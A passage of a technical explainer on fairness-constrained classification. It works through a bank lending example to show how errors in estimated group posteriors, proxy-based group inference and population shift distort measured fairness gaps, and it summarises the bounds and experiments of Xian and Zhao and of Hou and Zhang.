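If the group model assigns the same posterior to people whose weights should differ, no choice of λ can correct the error. Suppose the model's posteriors are correct for T1 and T3, but it assigns both T2 and T4 the average of their true posteriors, 0.5. Their estimated weights are then zero, so the bank never reverses its decisions on them, whatever λ is. Once it has approved T3, it can narrow the gap further only by refusing T1 applicants, 80% of whom would repay.

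These are the lowest error rates the bank can reach when it tunes λ on recorded groups, with lotteries among tied applicants where necessary:

| Tolerance | True posterior | Estimates halfway to 0.5 | T2 and T4 confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 34.75% | 34.75% | 34.75% |
| 0.10 | 36.25% | 36.25% | 39.75% |
| 0 | 37.75% | 37.75% | 44.75% |

The confusion does not raise the error rate at a tolerance of 0.20, because the optimal rule does not change the decisions for T2 and T4 at that tolerance. At full parity, it raises the error rate by seven percentage points. Using the recorded groups keeps the gap within tolerance in every row, so a poor group model reduces accuracy.

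If the bank also uses these estimates to measure the gap, then after approving T3 it calculates a gap of (1.2 + 0 − 1.2)/4 = 0 and concludes that it has reached parity. The true gap is still 0.20. Because its error rate is only 34.75%, the bank would also conclude that reaching parity had added little error.

### Calibration and multicalibration

The model that confuses T2 with T4 is calibrated. Among the people to whom it gives a 50% chance of being in group 1, exactly half are in group 1. The measured gap is still wrong, because the bank's decisions about these people are related to their group. The bank approves T2 applicants, 70% of whom are in group 1, and refuses T4 applicants, 30% of whom are in group 1.

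Calibration therefore has to hold within the sets of people that the decision rule separates. The rule uses only the estimated outcome probability and the estimated group posterior. If the estimated posterior matches group 1's true share among people with the same pair of values, then the average estimated weight over the approved applicants equals the average true weight, and the measured gap is correct. In the example, the bank would have to check the people with an estimated posterior of 0.5 separately by outcome probability, and it would find that group 1 makes up 70% of those with η = 0.56 and 30% of those with η = 0.20.

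A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated within each of many sets at once. In *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, the current version of their paper on linear post-processing, Xian and Zhao (2024) show that their classifier can violate the fairness constraint by at most the multicalibration error of the group predictor. A predictor can have low multicalibration error and still be imprecise about individuals. If it gave everyone with the same outcome probability the correct average group probability for those people, the measured gap would be right, but the bank would lose accuracy because it could not tell them apart. Xian and Zhao advise users who need a high level of fairness to calibrate the group predictor on additional labelled data before solving the linear programme.

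They also prove a bound that does not require calibration. For each group, divide the estimated and true posteriors by their respective averages over all applicants, and take the average absolute difference between the results. Let ε be the largest of these values over the groups. With a tolerance of δ on the estimated gap, the true gap is at most δ + ε. In the example, ε is 0.25 for the cautious model and 0.20 for the one that confuses T2 with T4. The bound can be reached in both cases. A tolerance of 0.25 leads to a true gap of 0.50 with the cautious model, and a tolerance of zero leads to a true gap of 0.20 with the other model.

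The corresponding bound on accuracy is much looser. If the highest possible risk of a decision is 1, errors in the group predictor raise the expected error by at most

2 · min(1−δ, ε/(δ+ε)).

With ε = 0.01, this is 18 percentage points at a tolerance of 0.10 and 100 points, which is no limit at all, at a tolerance of 0.01. The numbers are too pessimistic to plan with, but the dependence on δ is informative: the same error in the group predictor can do more damage when the constraint is strict. An error in the outcome model has a bound that does not depend on δ. For two classes it is twice the average error in η. (The introduction to the paper attributes the greater sensitivity at strict tolerances to the outcome model, but in the theorem only the group predictor's term depends on the tolerance.)

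### From errors in probabilities to wrong decisions

The reason strict constraints magnify errors is visible in the rule itself. The bank approves when 2η(x) − 1 − λw(x) is positive. Call this quantity the applicant's score. If the bank uses estimates η̂ and ŵ, the score is off by at most

2|η̂(x) − η(x)| + λ|ŵ(x) − w(x)|.

The bank can therefore decide wrongly only about people whose true score is closer to zero than this. Each wrong decision adds the size of the true score to the penalised total, so at a given λ the average increase is at most the average of the expression above. The error in the fairness weight is multiplied by λ, so a bank can tolerate a poor group model only when the correction it needs, and hence λ, is small.

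The damage is usually smaller than this, because few people have scores near zero. Suppose the share of applicants with a score within t of zero is at most proportional to t^γ. If the estimation error is t, only these applicants can receive a wrong decision, and each wrong decision adds at most t to the damage, so the total is at most of order t^(1+γ). When scores are spread evenly around zero, γ = 1, and cutting the estimation error to a tenth cuts this bound to a hundredth.

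Hou and Zhang use this argument to bound the excess risk, which is the amount by which a learned classifier's error rate exceeds that of the optimal fair one. Leaving out constants, their bound is

λ · (safety margin on the tolerance) + (error in η)^(1+γ) + (λ · error in w)^(1+γ).

The bound requires that the unconstrained rule's gap not be too close to the tolerance, because otherwise the bank can't reliably tell whether it needs a correction.

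### A margin on the tolerance

The first term comes from Hou and Zhang's way of guaranteeing the constraint. Even when groups are recorded, the bank measures the gap on a sample, and a rule that only just meets the tolerance on that sample will exceed it in the population about half the time. Most methods guarantee only that this excess vanishes as the sample grows. Hou and Zhang want the true gap to be within tolerance with a stated probability, such as 95%, at the bank's sample size and for any distribution of applicants.

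As with other plug-in methods, the bank fits its two models on one part of its records. On the other part, it measures the gap with the recorded groups and picks the smallest λ for which

measured gap ≤ tolerance − margin.

The margin has to cover the sampling error of whichever rule the search chooses, so it has to hold for every λ at once. This is possible because the candidate rules differ only in λ, which keeps the family's Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension (a measure of how flexibly a family of classifiers can fit data) at 2 or less, however complicated the two models are. The largest sampling error over the family then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the bound on it depends on the population only through the number of records in each group.

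For the guarantee to hold, the tolerance must be at least twice the margin. A blind bank needs an extra allowance for people whose estimated weight has the wrong sign, because a wrong sign could make the correction widen the gap. An aware bank doesn't, since it knows each person's group. Wrong signs can also sometimes make the gap widen as λ rises, which never happens with the true weights. Hou and Zhang therefore suggest searching a grid of λ values for blind classifiers, though in practice they used bisection and it worked well.

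The constants in the theorem make the guarantee hard to use. For equal opportunity with a 95% guarantee, the margin is about 378/√n, where n is the number of people with positive outcomes in each group. For the margin to be at most half of a 0.10 tolerance, a bank would need about 57 million repayers from each group. Hou and Zhang did not try to find the smallest valid margin, and in their experiments they replaced it with √(ln 20/n), where n counts the positive outcomes in both groups together. With 600 positive outcomes, this is about 0.07. The theorem doesn't cover this smaller margin, so whether it works has to be judged from the experiments.

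A margin also lowers accuracy. If the bank in the four-type example aims for a gap of 0.06 instead of 0.10, its error rate rises by 0.04 × 0.15, or 0.6 percentage points.

### When the tolerance is too strict for the sample

Hou and Zhang then derive the minimax excess risk for equal opportunity. This is the lowest excess risk that a method can guarantee in the least favourable population, here among methods that satisfy the constraint with the stated probability. The best possible estimate of a probability that varies with the inputs has an error of order N^(−β/(2β+d)), where N is the total number of records, d is the number of inputs, and β measures how smoothly the probability varies with the inputs. With five inputs and β = 2, halving the error takes about 23 times as much data.

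For an aware bank, the lower bound is

(error in η)^(1+γ),

which is the same as for classification without a fairness constraint. The upper bound for their own method has one more term, of order λ/√N, for the margin. Hou and Zhang suspect that this term is unavoidable but have not proved it. In either case λ is at most 1, so the constraint never magnifies the errors.

For a blind bank, the lower bound has three terms:

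λ · min(1/√N, δ) + (λ · error in r)^(1+γ) + ((1+λ) · error in η)^(1+γ).

The second term is new because the bank now has to estimate the attribute posterior among positives, r(x). All three terms grow with λ, which for a blind bank can be as large as about 1/δ. Tightening the tolerance therefore makes the best fair classifier harder to learn. Hou and Zhang call this counterintuitive because a tighter tolerance leaves fewer classifiers to choose from. Xian and Zhao had found a similar 1/δ dependence for their own algorithm, and Hou and Zhang show that no algorithm can avoid it.

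When the tolerance δ is as small as the error in r(x), the product of λ and that error can be of order one. In that case, the excess risk stays at a constant level as more data are added, until the error falls below δ.

The earlier population, in which half of applicants are certain to repay and half are certain to default, shows how this happens. Its constraint is demographic parity, but the mechanism is the same. The unconstrained gap was one percentage point. At a tolerance of half a percentage point, the best blind rule had an error rate of 25% and a λ of 50.

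Now suppose the bank has 1,000 records from each group. The measured gap of a rule that approves about half of the applicants has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, more than four times the tolerance. The bank therefore cannot distinguish this population from one in which the gap is several times larger. To be confident of meeting the constraint in every population it cannot rule out, it has to approve repayers and defaulters at almost the same rate, which gives an error rate of about 50%. The excess risk is 25 percentage points, which equals λδ = 50 × 0.005, the first term of the lower bound. To measure the gap to within a quarter of a percentage point with 95% confidence, the bank would need about 300,000 records from each group.

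This population is extreme. A blind bank whose inputs predict the group well is much closer to the aware case.

### Simulations and census data

Hou and Zhang tested their method on simulated data with five normally distributed inputs, under equal opportunity. They used 1,000 records to fit the models, 1,000 to choose λ and 5,000 to test the result, and repeated this 100 times. They compared it with Chen and colleagues' bias scores and with Zeng and colleagues' plug-in rule. The results for blind classifiers were:

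| Tolerance | Method | Average gap | 95th percentile of the gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Hou and Zhang | 0.043 | 0.091 | 31.2% |
| 0.08 | Bias scores | 0.082 | 0.157 | 27.8% |
| 0.08 | Plug-in rule | 0.097 | 0.202 | 27.2% |
| 0.08 | Optimal rule | | | 26.3% |
| 0.20 | Hou and Zhang | 0.131 | 0.198 | 25.3% |
| 0.20 | Bias scores | 0.200 | 0.274 | 22.4% |
| 0.20 | Plug-in rule | 0.213 | 0.308 | 22.1% |
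| 0.20 | Optimal rule | | | 21.7% |

The two competing methods roughly meet the tolerance on average, so an individual bank has a large chance of exceeding it. The plug-in rule's gap varied the most between runs. Hou and Zhang attribute this to the rule measuring the gap with estimated weights instead of recorded groups. Bias scores use the recorded groups but no margin.

Much of the difference in error rates arises because the methods aim for different gaps. With a tolerance of 0.17, Hou and Zhang's method had a 95th percentile of 0.182 and an error rate of 26.7%. With a tolerance of 0.11, bias scores had a 95th percentile of 0.175 and an error rate of 26.3%. A bank could therefore get about the same result from bias scores by setting a stricter tolerance than it needs. Hou and Zhang add a way to work out how much stricter it should be.

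When the classifier used the group (the aware case), the optimal error rate was 16.1% at a tolerance of 0.08 and 15.5% at 0.20. Tightening the tolerance from 0.20 to 0.08 raised the optimal error rate by 0.6 percentage points for aware classifiers and 4.6 points for blind ones. Blind classifiers also had a larger excess error over the optimal rule (4.9 points at 0.08, against 2.2 for aware ones), but their excess did not grow much faster than that of aware classifiers as the tolerance tightened. In this simulation, most of the error that the tighter tolerance added for the blind classifier came from the constraint itself and would remain with unlimited data.

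They used the Adult census data with sex as the attribute, fitting on 16,000 records, choosing λ on another 16,000 and testing on the remaining 16,842. At a tolerance of 0.04, their blind classifier had an average gap of 0.028, compared with 0.039 for bias scores and 0.066 for the plug-in rule. All three had error rates of about 15%. The aware version did no better than the blind one, and their error rates were within 0.1 points of each other at every tolerance. Adult is therefore a weak test of how much worse a classifier does without access to the attribute.

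The smaller margin did not reliably keep the gap within the tolerance. The 95th percentile of the gap exceeded the tolerance at all four levels tested, reaching 0.059 at a tolerance of 0.04, so the method broke the constraint in more than 5% of runs at each level. Some of this may be measurement noise. In the simulation, for example, the test data contained only about 600 positives from the smaller group, which makes each measured gap uncertain by about two percentage points.

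### When nobody recorded the group

So far the bank has had a record of each past applicant's group. A lender that never asked for race has no such record and must infer the group even in its training data, usually from proxies such as surname and address. Census tables give the share of each group among people with a given surname and among residents of a given neighbourhood. If surname and neighbourhood are independent within each group, Bayes' rule gives the combined odds as the product of the two odds divided by the odds in the population. American analysts call this method Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding.

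Suppose group 1 is 10% of the population, and someone has a 30% chance of being in group 1 based on their surname and a 20% chance based on their neighbourhood. The combined odds are (3/7 × 1/4)/(1/9) = 0.96, so the estimate is 49%. This estimate is wrong if people in the same group who share a surname tend to live near each other, or if the bank's applicants differ from the residents counted in the census.

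Even a perfectly calibrated proxy can give the wrong gap. Write Z for the proxies. The usual estimate counts each applicant toward group 1 in proportion to P(A=1 | Z), and toward group 0 in proportion to the rest. Its expected value is

true gap − E[Cov(f, A | Z)]/(P(A=1)P(A=0)).

The covariance measures whether, among people with the same surname and address, the bank approves members of group 1 more often than members of group 0. If so, the estimate is too low, because the method spreads the difference evenly over both groups. If the decision depends only on Z, the covariance is zero and the estimate is correct.

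In the four-type example, suppose the only proxy is which of two neighbourhoods an applicant lives in. The bank uses the unconstrained rule, which approves T1 and T2 and has a true gap of 0.50.

| Who lives where | Share of group 1 | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| T1 and T2 in the north, T3 and T4 in the south | 75% and 25% | 0.50 |
| T1 and T4 in the north, T2 and T3 in the south | 55% and 45% | 0 |

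The neighbourhood shares are exactly right in both rows. In the second row, the bank approves half of the applicants in each neighbourhood, so the estimated gap is zero even though a real gap exists.

Assigning everyone to their most likely group gives a different estimate with a different bias. If the bank knew the true q(x) for each type and rounded it, it would place T1 and T2 in group 1 and the others in group 0. It would then measure approval rates of 100% for group 1 and 0% for group 0, a gap of 1.00. Using the same probabilities as weights gives the correct gap of 0.50. Rounding exaggerates the gap here because it counts approved members of group 0 in group 1 and refused members of group 1 in group 0. In other populations, rounding can hide a gap.

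For equal opportunity, the bank would need each group's share among people with the same proxies who repaid, which census tables do not contain.

A bank that wants to avoid assumptions can calculate the range of gaps consistent with its data. In a neighbourhood where group 1's share is p and the approval rate is a, approved members of group 1 make up between max(0, a+p−1) and min(a, p) of the residents. For the second row of the table, this allows any gap from −0.90 to 0.90. If the proxies identified the four types, the range would shrink to 0.50 alone, because the bank approves all or none of each type. Such bounds are useful only if the proxies nearly determine either the group or the decision.

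Assuming a sign for the covariance gives a one-sided bound on the true gap. If the bank has reason to think it approves group 1 at least as often as group 0 among people with the same proxies, the weighted estimate is a lower bound. Collecting some group labels is the most reliable correction. If 2,000 randomly chosen applicants report their group and the groups are equally common, the bank can estimate the gap without any proxy, with a standard error of about two percentage points. People who refuse to answer may differ from those who agree, which would bias this estimate.

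These problems concern measuring the gap. An inferred group may still be good enough for choosing which applicants' decisions to change, if it ranks the applicants' weights correctly and the bank has recorded the groups of some applicants, which it can use to choose λ.

### When the population changes

The attribute posterior depends on the population. Suppose group 1's share of applicants falls from 50% to 20%, while the mix of types within each group stays the same. By Bayes' rule, everyone's odds of being in group 1 are then a quarter of what they were, so T1's posterior falls from 0.80 to 0.50 and T3's from 0.20 to about 0.06.

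The rule that approves T1 and T3 still has no gap, because it still approves half of each group, so the bank can leave it unchanged. But if the bank updates only part of its model, using the new share of 20% with the old posteriors, no type has a negative weight. T3's is zero, and even T4's is slightly positive. The bank then finds no approvals that would narrow the gap, and it can reach parity only by refusing everybody. If each type's repayment rate has not changed, refusing everybody has an error rate of 45%, compared with 39% for the existing rule.

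The old posteriors also distort the measurement. If the bank uses them to weight its new applicants, the unchanged rule appears to favour group 0 by about 6 percentage points.

Another kind of shift changes how common each type is but leaves q(x) and η(x) correct. Suppose T3 falls from 25% to 10% of applicants and the other types rise to 30% each. Group 1 becomes 56% of applicants. The rule that approves T1 and T3 now approves 46% of group 1 and 32% of group 0, a gap of 15 points. The bank's two models are still correct, but the bank needs a new base rate and a new λ.

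The bank can detect the second kind of shift from current applicants' inputs and predicted groups, since the models remain valid, but it cannot detect a change in q(x) itself this way. For that, it has to ask some of its current applicants for their group. A margin like Hou and Zhang's does not account for a change in q(x), because it covers only sampling error when new applicants come from the same distribution as the calibration records.
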